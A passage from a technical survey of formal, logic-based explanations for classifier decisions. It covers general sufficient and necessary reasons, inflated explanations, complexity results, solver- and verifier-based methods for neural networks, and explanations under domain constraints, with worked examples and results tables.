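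Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, define an operator that makes only this comparison:

∀̄xᵢ·Δ = Δ ∧ (Δ|xᵢ)

The operator keeps an instance if it is in the class and would still be in the class with X set to xᵢ. Applying the operator to all the values of the instance being explained gives the general reason for the decision.

We can do this for the 42-year-old by starting from the six "yes" combinations in the table. The operator for "age 40 or over" removes none of them, because raising someone's age never turns a "yes" into a "no". The operator for "BMI 27 to 30" removes only people under 18 with a BMI of 30 or over, who would get a "no" with a BMI of 28. The general reason covers the other five combinations:

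(age ≥ 18 ∧ BMI ≥ 27) ∨ (age ≥ 40 ∧ BMI ≥ 25)

It shows that the person could have been as young as 18 or had a BMI as low as 25, but not both.

The general reason is also the weakest formula that guarantees the decision and uses only "and", "or" and literals that are true of the instance. For the complete reason, the literals must be the instance's own values. "BMI at least 25" is true of someone with a BMI of 28, but it isn't one of the person's values, so only the general reason can use it. The complete reason always implies the general reason, which implies the class formula. If every feature is yes/no, the two reasons are the same.

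General reasons are no harder to construct. In an or-decomposable circuit, we replace every literal that is false of the instance with 0 and leave the rest alone. In a decision graph, we use the same construction as before with wider escape clauses. For any branch that doesn't contain the instance's value, the escape is now "any value outside this branch". For the 42-year-old, this gives

BMI ≥ 25 ∧ age ≥ 18 ∧ (BMI ≥ 27 ∨ age < 18 ∨ age ≥ 40)

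which is equivalent to the formula above. The 2026 programs for random forests and Bayesian networks can produce general reasons too.

### Lara's general sufficient reasons

Darwiche illustrates the next step with a patient called Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. A classifier for some disease answers "yes" for her. It answers "no" to everyone without diabetes, and its decisions for people with diabetes are:

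| | Type A | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normal weight | yes | yes | no | no |
| Overweight | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The complete reason for the decision on Lara is that she has diabetes and either is overweight or has type A. This gives two sufficient reasons, "diabetes and overweight" and "diabetes and type A".

Lara's general reason covers all nine "yes" entries in the table, because making someone overweight or giving them type A never turns a "yes" into a "no". It is therefore the same as the class formula, which describes everyone who gets a "yes" and is not specific to Lara. We need the general reason's prime implicants for an explanation closer to her case.

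With more than two values, we can weaken a term by allowing an extra value as well as by dropping a literal. A prime implicant is an implicant that we can't weaken in either way. Lara's general reason has three:

- diabetes, and overweight
- diabetes, and type A or B
- diabetes, and underweight or overweight, and type A, B or AB

Ji and Darwiche keep only the variable-minimal prime implicants, those for which no other prime implicant uses a proper subset of the same features. These are the general sufficient reasons. They drop the third term because it uses diabetes, weight and blood type, while each of the others uses only two of these features.

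They drop such terms because replacing each literal with the instance's own value would not give a sufficient reason. With Lara's values, the first two terms become exactly her two sufficient reasons, but the third becomes "diabetes, overweight and type A", which contains more than it needs. Ji and Darwiche prove that the variable-minimal terms always become sufficient reasons, and that every sufficient reason arises in this way. In 2020, Choi and colleagues had proposed explanations with several values per literal, but they did not require terms to be variable-minimal, so their version would include the third term.

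If we drop it, neither of the remaining terms covers an underweight person with diabetes and type AB, who also gets a "yes". So we can't always reconstruct the general reason from the general sufficient reasons, whereas the complete reason is always the "or" of the ordinary sufficient reasons.

General sufficient reasons can also distinguish classifiers that ordinary sufficient reasons can't. Ji and Darwiche describe two classifiers that both answer "yes" for an overweight patient aged 55 or over with blood type A. Both decisions have the same two sufficient reasons: being 55 or over with type A, and being 55 or over and overweight. The general reasons combine the age condition with type A or B for the first classifier, and with type A or O for the second. The second classifier's general reasons also allow normal weight in place of being overweight.

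### Every violation changes the decision

At least one way of violating an ordinary necessary reason changes the decision, but not every way has to. Lara's necessary reasons are "diabetes" and "overweight or type A". She can violate the second in six ways, by becoming underweight or normal weight and having blood type B, AB or O, but only three of these lead to a "no".

The general necessary reasons are the variable-minimal prime implicates of the general reason. Lara has three:

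- diabetes
- overweight, or type A, B or AB
- underweight or overweight, or type A or B

To violate the second, she must have type O and be underweight or of normal weight. To violate the third, she must be of normal weight and have type AB or O. These are the same three changes that work, and the three that don't are excluded. Ji and Darwiche prove that violating a general necessary reason always changes the decision, provided the other features stay the same. They also prove that if a change violates an ordinary necessary reason and changes the decision, it violates a general one as well.

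The guarantee depends on keeping only variable-minimal clauses. Ji and Darwiche construct a classifier with three features, each with three values, in which one prime implicate of the general reason mentions all three features. Violating it means changing all three values, and no way of doing so changes the decision, although changing two of them to the right values does. This prime implicate isn't variable-minimal, so it doesn't count as a general necessary reason.

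The condition also makes these reasons easier to compute. We write the general reason as an "and" of clauses and repeatedly combine pairs of clauses with a discrete version of resolution. This rule takes two clauses with different literals on the same feature, keeps only the values that both literals allow, and joins the rest with "or". Ji and Darwiche prove that we can discard every clause that isn't variable-minimal as soon as it appears. For the 42-year-old, the last of the three clauses from the construction above mentions both age and BMI, so we discard it. The general necessary reasons are "age at least 18" and "BMI at least 25".

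These are much more useful than the ordinary necessary reasons, "age 40 or over" and "BMI 27 to 30". A BMI of 32 violates the latter without changing the decision, but any BMI under 25 changes it.

Here too, some information is lost. If the person were 30 with a BMI of 26, the decision would be "no", although neither change alone is enough. The general reason implies the clause "age at least 40 or BMI at least 27", which describes this possibility but isn't variable-minimal. Someone who can lower their BMI only a little might want to know about such combinations, so it seems worth keeping the general reason to answer further questions.

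### Inflated explanations

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute similar explanations without compiling the classifier. The method starts from one sufficient reason and goes through its features in some order. It builds an inflated explanation by adding as many values to each feature as it can while a logic solver confirms that the decision is still guaranteed.

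One of their examples is a course grade. The final score is the larger of a project mark R and

0.3·Q + 0.6·X + 0.1·H

where Q, X and H are the marks for the quiz, exam and homework, all out of 10. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8 gets a B, and Q = 5 ∧ R = 8 is a sufficient reason. To inflate it, we first raise Q. In the worst case X and H are both 10, so the weighted sum is 0.3·Q + 7, which stays below 9 as long as Q is below about 6.67. Lowering Q is harmless, because R keeps the score at 8 or above. R itself can be anything from 7 up to, but not including, 9. Izza and colleagues search in steps of 0.2, so they get

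0 ≤ Q ≤ 6.6 ∧ 7 ≤ R ≤ 8.8

The student can now see that a quiz mark of 0 would have made no difference.

The same method works for unordered values. In another example, a classifier labels a young driver with a red car as an accident risk. Inflating the explanation for this decision extends it to any driver who is young or senior and whose car is red, blue, green or black.

The order in which we widen the features can affect the result. If we start with "age 40 or over and BMI 27 to 30" and widen age first, we get "age at least 18 and BMI at least 27". If we widen BMI first, we get "age at least 40 and BMI at least 25". These are the two general sufficient reasons for the 42-year-old's decision. Izza and colleagues require the features to form a sufficient reason and each set of values to be as large as possible. The two approaches agree here because, for features with finitely many values,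 this requirement is equivalent to Ji and Darwiche's definition. But the procedure widens each feature completely before moving to the next, so it can miss explanations that widen several features partway.

Izza and colleagues tested it on random forests with 100 trees each, trained on 38 datasets. The table gives averages for five of them.

| Dataset | Features | Features in the sufficient reason | Seconds to find it | Values or intervals added | Seconds to inflate it |
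|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 5.6 | 0.19 | 7.0 | 0.40 |
| banknote | 4 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 156.6 | 0.22 |
| german | 21 | 12.3 | 0.36 | 149.0 | 4.20 |
| magic | 10 | 6.3 | 0.25 | 831.7 | 6.84 |
| wpbc | 33 | 19.9 | 0.80 | 211.2 | 144.48 |

Inflation took 7.11 seconds on average over the 38 datasets, but wpbc accounted for more than half of the total time. Only three datasets allowed no widening, probably because their features have just two values. The large numbers of added intervals show how narrow the original explanations were and how finely 100 trees divide a numeric feature.

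Izza and colleagues also define inflated contrastive explanations, which give a set of new values for each feature that has to change. These explanations have a weaker guarantee than general necessary reasons, because only at least one choice of values from those sets has to change the decision.

### Intervals and other shapes

More recent work looks for faster ways to find the intervals, or for alternatives to them. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) also widens a sufficient reason one feature at a time. The method computes each bound by solving an optimization problem rather than by moving the bound in small steps, so it avoids the rounding in the grade example. It keeps the ranges already found while it works on the next feature, so the order of the features can presumably still affect the result.

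If every feature gets one interval, the explanation is always a box. The general reason for the 42-year-old covers an L-shaped part of the table, so describing it takes two overlapping boxes. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) allows regions of other shapes for neural networks, and compares them with boxes on a model of heart-attack risk. The new regions covered larger areas in the pairs of features examined, although they didn't always contain the corresponding box. They were faster to compute than ordinary sufficient reasons, because each one needs a single call to a logic solver. When the method started from a box, it produced a strictly larger region. But a larger region isn't necessarily a better explanation for a person, because a box is easier to put into words.

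For a single decision tree, the easiest explanation to compute is the path that the instance follows. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) uses such paths, written as a lower and an upper bound for each feature. Computing one takes time proportional to the number of features plus the depth of the tree. In the age and BMI tree, the 42-year-old's path gives "age at least 40 and BMI at least 25", which happens to be a general sufficient reason. The other general sufficient reason, "age at least 18 and BMI at least 27", isn't on any path, because the tree splits people at age 40 before testing their BMI. Ji and Darwiche object to path explanations because two trees that make identical decisions can give different paths, whereas general sufficient reasons depend only on the decisions.

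## How hard are these explanations to compute, and how large do they get?

How hard an explanation is to compute depends on the classifier and on the task. The task might be to find one sufficient reason, find a shortest one, list them all, or check whether a particular feature occurs in any of them. Finding a shortest reason is easy for a linear classifier but NP-hard for a single decision tree.

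### The complexity of each task

Each of these tasks involves checking whether a set of feature values guarantees the decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard this check is, and how hard it is to find a shortest reason, for decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks. The table also covers OBDDs, random forests and the question about a single feature.

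| Classifier | Check a set of values | Find one sufficient reason | Find a shortest one | Does a feature occur in any? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| OBDD | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | in NP |
| Linear | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Random forest | coNP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
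| Neural network | coNP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The entries for shortest reasons refer to the yes/no question "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" The terms mean the following:

- *Polynomial:* some algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size.
- *NP:* every "yes" answer has a proof that we can check in polynomial time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones that are themselves in NP.
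- *coNP:* the same as NP, but with quick proofs for "no" answers. One completion with a different decision proves that a set of values is not enough.
- *Σ₂ᵖ:* every "yes" answer has a proof that we could check in polynomial time if we could solve NP problems instantly. Researchers believe that the hardest of these problems are harder than anything in NP.

Checking whether a set of feature values is sufficient for a decision is easy for a decision tree or an OBDD, because we can see whether any path that fits the values ends in the other class. For a linear classifier, we give every free feature its least favourable value and see whether the total still gives the same decision.

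Neural networks allow no such shortcut, because they can compute any logical circuit. Barceló and colleagues show this by building each gate from ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A "not" is max(0, 1 − x), and an "and" of n inputs is max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)). Checking a set of values for such a network is therefore as hard as checking whether a circuit can ever output 1. Random forests can represent a CNF of m clauses with one small tree per clause and m − 1 trees that always vote "no", so "yes" wins only if all the clause trees vote for it.

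### Why shortest reasons are hard even for a tree

Barceló and colleagues use a graph problem to prove that finding a shortest reason is NP-hard for decision trees. A simpler proof uses the hitting-set problem, also NP-hard, which is to find the smallest set that shares an element with each of several given sets, such as {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}.

We add one extra feature for each set, name these features P, Q and R, and build a tree that tests them in order. As soon as one is positive, the tree tests the features in the matching set and answers "yes" if at least one of those is positive. If P, Q and R are all negative, it answers "yes" immediately.

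Take the instance in which P, Q and R are negative and A, B, C and D are positive. To guarantee the "yes", we must fix either the extra feature of each set as negative or one of the set's own features as positive. Fixing an extra feature is never better than fixing a feature from its set, so the shortest sufficient reasons have the same length as the smallest hitting set, which here is {B, C}. Since the tree always tests features in the order P, Q, R, A, B, C, D, it is also an OBDD, so the problem is NP-hard for OBDDs too.

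### Does a feature occur in any reason?

We may want to know whether a feature, such as gender, occurs in any sufficient reason for a decision. This is easy to check for decision trees. Darwiche and Ji prove that a decision has at most one necessary reason for each leaf with a different class, so we can list all the necessary reasons and look for the feature there. A feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some necessary one.

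Linear classifiers are harder. Suppose that each positive feature adds its weight to a total, and that the classifier answers "yes" if the total is at least 4. Three features have weights 1, 2 and 3, a fourth feature Z has weight 1, and all four are positive. Z occurs in a sufficient reason, since its weight and the weight of 3 add up to exactly 4. If we change the first three weights to 1, 1 and 4, Z no longer occurs in any sufficient reason, because that would require some of the other weights to add up to exactly 3, and no combination of them does.

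In general, to decide whether Z matters, we have to determine whether some of the other weights add up to a particular total. This is essentially the number-partitioning problem that made naive Bayes classifiers hard to compile, and it is again hard only when the weights have many digits.

### Listing all the reasons

Listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision takes at least as long as writing them down, so at best the time grows moderately with the length of the list. Marques-Silva and colleagues showed that this is possible for linear classifiers. For a decision tree, we can list the few necessary reasons and compute their minimal hitting sets, which takes quasi-polynomial time. An OBDD may have too many necessary reasons for this method. For a random forest or a neural network, finding even one sufficient reason can take exponential time.

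### Running the checks with a solver

The deletion procedure from the first section needs one check per feature. Ignatiev and colleagues run these checks without compiling the classifier. They translate the classifier into constraints. After removing a value, they use a solver to search for an instance that agrees with the remaining values but gets a different decision. If there is none, the removed value was unnecessary.

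One of their examples is a classifier that takes two integers. It outputs 2 if neither is positive, and 1 otherwise. For the inputs 3 and 2, the output is 1, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Free the first number and keep the second at 2. The solver looks for a first number that makes the output 2. There is none, so the first number isn't needed.
2. Free the second number as well. The solver finds the inputs 0 and 0, for which the output is 2, so the second number has to stay.

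The sufficient reason is "the second number is 2". If we free the numbers in the opposite order, it is "the first number is 3". In step 1, the solver uses the constraints to rule out infinitely many integers. We could not do this by listing instances.

For a neural network, the constraints also have to describe the ReLU neurons. Ignatiev and colleagues give each neuron an output y and a spare variable s, neither of which can be negative, and require that

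weighted sum = y − s

A switch that is either 0 or 1 forces either y or s to be zero. If the weighted sum is 3, then y = 3 and s = 0. If it is −2, then y = 0 and s = 2. Apart from the switches, all the constraints are linear, so a standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs can handle them. In the worst case, the solver takes exponential time because it may have to try many combinations of switch values.

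One set of tests used 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features and neural networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Finding one sufficient reason on a laptop took an average of 0.06 to 0.85 seconds, depending on the dataset. The reasons contained about 60% of the features on average.

### Finding a shortest reason with a solver

To find a shortest reason, Ignatiev and colleagues use hitting sets. We can follow their method on Greg, whom C1 = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W) admits with the values E, ¬F, ¬G and W:

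1. Start with the empty set. The solver finds an applicant who differs from Greg only in failing the exam and whom C1 rejects. Every sufficient reason must therefore contain E.
2. Try {E}. The solver finds a rejected applicant who passed the exam but differs from Greg on F and W. Every sufficient reason must therefore contain ¬F or W.
3. Try {E, W}, a smallest set that meets both requirements. The solver finds no rejected applicant with these values, so E ∧ W is a shortest sufficient reason.

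Each candidate is a smallest set that meets the requirements, so no shorter set could work. But the number of rounds can grow exponentially, and each round requires finding a smallest hitting set and running a check.

For three of the 12 datasets, the program couldn't find a shortest reason for every instance within half an hour. On the hepatitis dataset, which has 19 features, finding a shortest reason took an average of 2.89 seconds, compared with 0.06 for a reason not guaranteed to be shortest, and reduced the average length from 11.4 features to 9.4. Ignatiev and colleagues doubt that this reduction is worth the extra time.

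Images were much harder. For networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in images of 784 pixels, computing one sufficient reason took about 53 seconds, and the reason contained 64% of the pixels on average. The program could not find a shortest reason for any image within an hour. Which pixels remained in a reason also depended on the order in which the procedure checked them. When it went from the top left corner to the bottom right, only the lower part of the image remained, because the procedure had already removed the upper part. Such a reason still guarantees the network's decision, but it is little help in understanding what makes the image a 1.

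Sufficient reasons for image classifications can be short. One decision by the digit network that Shi and colleagues compiled had a sufficient reason of three pixels, though the network's images were smaller and purely black and white.

### Solve each time or compile once?

Ignatiev and colleagues compared their results with the 2018 study of congressional votes. In that study, the shortest sufficient reasons for the naive Bayes classifier's decision on one Republican had nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks and found reasons with three to five votes for the same Republican. They suggest that neural networks may generalize better.

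This comparison reflects differences between the classifiers rather than between the two ways of computing explanations. Compilation and solving are both exact, so for the same classifier they draw on the same set of sufficient reasons. If a neural network has short sufficient reasons, compiling it does not make them longer.

A solver may need an exponential search for every check, while a compiler may need one only once, to build an OBDD, after which every check takes linear time. However, the compilation may never finish, and the exact compilers described earlier would have serious difficulty with the 2018 networks for images of 784 pixels.

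Suppose compilation takes half an hour and a solver takes a third of a second per explanation. Compilation then saves time only after about 5,400 explanations. Compilation might suit a bank that has to explain every loan decision, but not a researcher who wants to inspect a few. If we ask many different questions about each decision, compilation starts saving time after fewer decisions.

### How many reasons do real decisions have?

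Darwiche and Ji counted the reasons for decisions by ten decision trees learned from public datasets and five decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks. They used 13,963 instances and gave each algorithm 60 seconds per instance. Listing all the sufficient reasons timed out on 2,222 instances, while finding all the *shortest* ones timed out on only 37.

The table shows eight of the classifiers. The last two are the compiled graphs. The averages for sufficient reasons cover only the instances on which both programs finished.

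| Classifier | Features | Nodes | Sufficient reasons (average) | Time-outs | Shortest sufficient reasons (average) | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 13 | 726 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| isolet | 201 | 645 | 8.9 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| gisette | 111 | 231 | 3,288.4 | 486 | 95.5 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 734 | 6,681 | 1,851.6 | 657 | 7.5 | 8 |
| MNIST | 477 | 4,365 | 1,833.3 | 622 | 5.5 | 1 |
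| ohscal | 582 | 1,761 | 787.1 | 225 | 86.2 | 21 |
| math-skills | 46 | 3,693,629 | 9.6 | 26 | 7.6 | 0 |
| mooring | 22 | 14,468 | 145.4 | 14 | 20.9 | 7 |

The averages are probably too low, because the instances that timed out likely have the most reasons. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, 657 of 1,000 instances timed out.

The size of a classifier is a poor guide to how many sufficient reasons its decisions have. The math-skills graph has 3.7 million nodes, but its decisions had fewer than ten sufficient reasons on average. The tree for gisette has 231 nodes, and its decisions had thousands. The number presumably depends more on how many ways some features can make up for others.

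A typical adult or isolet decision has one or two shortest reasons, which a person could read. A typical gisette decision has 95, still too many to read, so we would need some other way to choose among them.

The program for shortest reasons searches the complete reason with a limit on length, which it raises from 0 until it finds a reason. For an "and" of two parts, it finds the reasons for one part that fit within the limit, assumes each in turn, and searches the other part with what is left of the limit. Greg's complete reason is E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). With a limit of 1, E leaves no room for the second part. With a limit of 2, there is room for either ¬F or W, which gives both of his sufficient reasons, E ∧ ¬F and E ∧ W. The program never builds the long terms that a full list of sufficient reasons would contain.

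### Why shortest necessary reasons are easier

Finding the shortest necessary reasons never timed out, and it took less than 0.03 seconds on average for every classifier, even the math-skills graph.

Darwiche and Ji's algorithm works on a complete reason in or-decomposable form. It first computes the length of the shortest necessary reason from the bottom up:

- A single literal has length 1.
- For an "or", add the lengths of the inputs. A clause that follows from the whole "or" must follow from each input, and the inputs have no features in common.
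- For an "and", take the smallest length among the inputs, since a clause that follows from one input also follows from the whole.

Luna's complete reason for admission was

R ∧ (E ∨ G) ∧ (E ∨ W) ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

The four parts have lengths 1, 2, 2 and 3. The smallest is 1, so R is her shortest necessary reason. The algorithm then drops every input of an "and" that is longer than the minimum and takes the necessary reasons from what remains. They all have the same length, so it doesn't need to check whether one contains another. This takes much less computation than listing all the necessary reasons.

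For sufficient reasons, we would reverse the rules, taking the minimum at an "or" and adding at an "and". But the inputs of an "and" can share features, and then adding counts some of them twice. For Luna, adding gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, although her shortest sufficient reasons have three literals. In E ∧ G ∧ R, for example, E satisfies two of the clauses. Finding the best way to share literals is the hitting-set problem again.

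With yes/no features, the shortest necessary reason is the smallest change that reverses the decision. Barceló and colleagues show that finding it without first computing a complete reason takes polynomial time for decision trees and is NP-complete for neural networks. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is harder in both cases. A single instance with the other decision proves that a change works, but a sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision for every setting of the remaining features.

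### Larger neural networks and smaller guarantees

The networks in Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 work had at most 20 hidden neurons. Later work replaces the general-purpose solver with a neural network verifier, a program designed to prove that a network's output can't change within some region of inputs. Most of this work also weakens the guarantee, which then holds only when the features outside the explanation stay within a small distance ε of their values in the instance, rather than for any values they could take.

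*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses ε = 0.01 for handwritten digits. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a free pixel can change by only 1% of that range. The explanation lists the pixels that must stay fixed to guarantee that such small changes to the others can't change the class. The three-pixel reason from the compiled network gave a much stronger guarantee, because it held for any values of the other pixels.

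The choice of ε also affects the explanation's size. When Bassan and colleagues raised it from 0.007 to 0.012, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels, and the average time from 53 to 110 seconds. If no change of size ε alters the network's decision, the explanation is empty.

### Abstraction and refinement

Bassan and colleagues speed up the checks by running them on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and replace exact outputs with ranges that are certain to contain the original network's outputs. If the range for the predicted class lies above the ranges for all other classes, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too.

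In one example, a network with three inputs and two classes predicts class 2. They fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary. In the smaller network, the range for class 2 is 31 to 59 and the range for class 1 is 12 to 28, so these two inputs are sufficient. If they fix only the third input, the ranges are 17 to 59 for class 2 and 4 to 28 for class 1. These overlap, so the check is inconclusive.

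The program then looks for a counterexample and runs it on the original network. If the class changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the example, the new ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, so the third input is enough on its own. With unlimited time, this method gives the same minimal explanation as running every check on the original network.

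| Dataset | ε | Time on the original network | Time with abstraction | Pixels in explanation at time limit, original | Pixels at time limit, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

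The time limits for the last two columns were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. The networks are larger than those of 2018 but still small for image recognition. Those for digits have several layers of 200 neurons, and those for each of the other datasets have two convolutional layers. Even with abstraction, explaining one traffic sign took almost three hours.

### When the verifier runs out of time

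For larger networks, the verifier times out on many checks. The usual remedy is to keep any feature whose check timed out. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, but it can cover most of an image. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) show this in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* for a digit-recognition network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons.

They instead sort the features into three groups. *Invariants* are features the verifier proved safe to vary, *counterfactuals* are those for which it found a change of class, and *unknowns* are those for which it timed out. While testing the remaining features, their program lets the unknowns vary too, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In their example image, the counterfactuals cover only a small area and point to a recognizable way to turn the digit into another.

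This can make the explanation larger than it needs to be. In their example with nine features from a breast-cancer dataset, the usual method keeps features 6, 7 and 9, which are provably enough to determine the class. The new method also keeps feature 8, because the class can change when features 7 and 8 vary together. Its explanation is less concise, but it gives the user a ranking of the features.

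### Removing many features at once

The deletion procedure has to check features one at a time, because values that can each be dropped alone can't always be dropped together. The decision about Greg still holds if the procedure drops either his previous application or his work experience, but not if it drops both.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by adding up how much each feature could raise a rival class's score relative to the predicted class's. For every rival, they compute a linear upper bound on the difference between the two scores. Suppose the bound starts at −7 and four free features could raise it by at most 4, 3, 2 and 1. The last three add up to 6, so those features can all vary at once without the rival winning. With several rivals, choosing the largest group of features that can safely vary is a knapsack problem, in which we fit as many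 items as possible within several weight limits.

These bounds are fast to compute on graphics processors, and Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. The explanations are still sufficient within the distance ε. But they are minimal only relative to the bounds, which may overestimate the harm, so an exact check could remove more features. Boumazouza and colleagues can run that check afterwards to measure the difference, at least where an exact verifier is fast enough.

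Another way to save time is to train a network to output a set of features with each prediction, so that an explanation takes about as long as a prediction. Bassan and colleagues list such self-explaining networks among the ways to avoid the computation that verification requires. But training a network to choose sufficient features doesn't prove that the features it chooses for a new image are sufficient, and proving this would again require a verifier.

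### Explaining with concepts instead of pixels

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) computes prime implicants for only the last layer of an image classifier, treating the neurons just before that layer as "concepts". The last layer is linear, so each check again only requires setting the free concepts to their least favourable values. With r concepts and K classes, the deletion procedure takes time proportional to K·r, about as long as running the last layer once, regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

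The resulting guarantee is that any image producing the same values for the selected concepts gets the same class, with no limit ε on how much the pixels change. However, every concept must have a bounded range, such as 0 to 1, and many modern networks use ReLU neurons, whose outputs have no upper limit. For those networks, Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from sample images, which turns the proof into a statistical guarantee.

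The concepts are also just neurons, which needn't correspond to anything recognizable, such as "pointy ears". To make the explanation readable, Hoarau and colleagues trace the selected concepts back to the image and display a heatmap. The tracing uses standard approximate methods, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the highlighted pixels. Changing the rest of the image while keeping those pixels could change the concepts' values, and with them the class.

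## What if some completions are impossible or unlikely?

A sufficient reason has to guarantee the decision for every completion, including those that describe inputs that never occur. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) gives an example from medicine. Suppose doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, and a decision about a patient has the sufficient reason "drug A and not drug B". No patient on drug A also takes drug B, so "drug A" would be enough in practice.

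Researchers have tried to shorten such explanations in two ways. One is to ignore completions that violate a known constraint. The other is to accept an explanation that makes the decision highly likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Ignoring impossible completions

Let φ be the classifier's formula for positive decisions, and let κ be a formula satisfied by exactly the possible instances. To explain a positive decision, Gorji and Rubin compute the sufficient reasons from

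κ → φ

which means "if the instance is possible, the decision is positive". This formula is true for every impossible instance, so an impossible completion can never prevent a term from being sufficient.

For example, let φ be A ∧ B and let κ be A → B, so that an instance with A but not B is impossible. We want to explain the decision on the instance with both A and B.

| A | B | φ | κ | κ → φ | κ ∧ φ |
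|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The column for κ → φ matches the column for A, so the sufficient reason shrinks from A ∧ B to A.

Using κ ∧ φ instead, which treats impossible instances as negative, gains nothing here because it gives A ∧ B again. It can also make explanations longer, because a term then has to guarantee that the instance is possible as well as that the decision is positive. For example, if φ were just A, the reason without any constraint would be A, but κ ∧ φ would still give A ∧ B.

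To explain a negative decision, we use κ → ¬φ. Negating κ → φ instead would give κ ∧ ¬φ, which has the same problem as κ ∧ φ. Choi and colleagues used the same kind of conditional when they encoded features with several intervals.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains one that takes the constraint into account. The constraint only removes completions, so the ordinary reason still guarantees the decision, but some of its literals may now be unnecessary. The constraint therefore never makes the shortest reason longer. If κ and φ are OBDDs with the same feature order, we can build an OBDD for κ → φ in polynomial time and use the existing algorithms on it.

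One of their examples is a company that decides which computer science graduates to interview. It looks at whether they took courses in logic (L), knowledge representation (K), probability (P) and artificial intelligence (A). The university has three rules: students must take P or L, A requires P, and K requires A or L.

| Courses taken | Reasons without the rules | Reasons with the rules |
|---|---|---|
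| P, A | ¬L ∧ P ∧ A | ¬L ∧ A |
| K, P, A | ¬L ∧ P ∧ A; K ∧ P | ¬L ∧ A; K |
| L, K | L ∧ K | K |
| L, K, P | L ∧ K; K ∧ P | K |
| L, K, P, A | L ∧ K; K ∧ P | K |

K becomes sufficient because anyone who took it must also have taken L or A. If they took L, they satisfy L ∧ K. If they took A, they must also have taken P, so they satisfy K ∧ P.

### Head injuries and tic-tac-toe

Gorji and Rubin also tested their method on two decision trees learned from data. The first predicts whether a patient with a head injury will make at least a moderate recovery within six months. They based it on 6,945 patients from a clinical trial, and it was about 76% accurate on the test data. Several features, such as age group, have more than two values, so Gorji and Rubin turned each value into a yes/no feature, with the constraint that exactly one value per original feature is true.

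For one patient, the path through the tree has five literals, and the only sufficient reason without the constraint has four, two of which rule out age groups 6 and 7. With the constraint, there is also a three-literal reason, which replaces those two with "age group 1". Conjoining the constraint with φ instead would give a single reason that mentions every possible value of features like age group.

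The shorter reason isn't clearly better, though, because it covers only patients in age group 1, while the longer one covers groups 1 to 5. Gorji and Rubin report both. General sufficient reasons use literals that can allow several values, so the longer reason could be written as a single condition on age.

About 95% of the instances they examined had a reason with at most two literals. For the other 5,440, the table gives the length of the shortest reason.

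| Literals in the shortest reason | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

The second tree predicts whether X has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. It uses 18 yes/no features, two for each square ("contains an X" and "contains an O"). In the example, X has filled the top row, and O has the two bottom corners. Under the constraint that no square contains both symbols, one reason for the prediction is that the top row is all X and the bottom middle square has no O. The second condition has nothing to do with a win in the top row, so it must come from the tree, which was 93% accurate.

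Gorji and Rubin then added the rule that X moves first and the players take turns. One of the new reasons is that the centre, middle right and bottom middle squares are empty and the bottom right square contains an O. This reason includes no X's and makes sense only as a deduction about the game. O would need three more squares to complete a line, which would give O four squares and leave X at most two, so O can't have won. The board isn't full, so the game isn't a draw either. If the game is over, X must have won.

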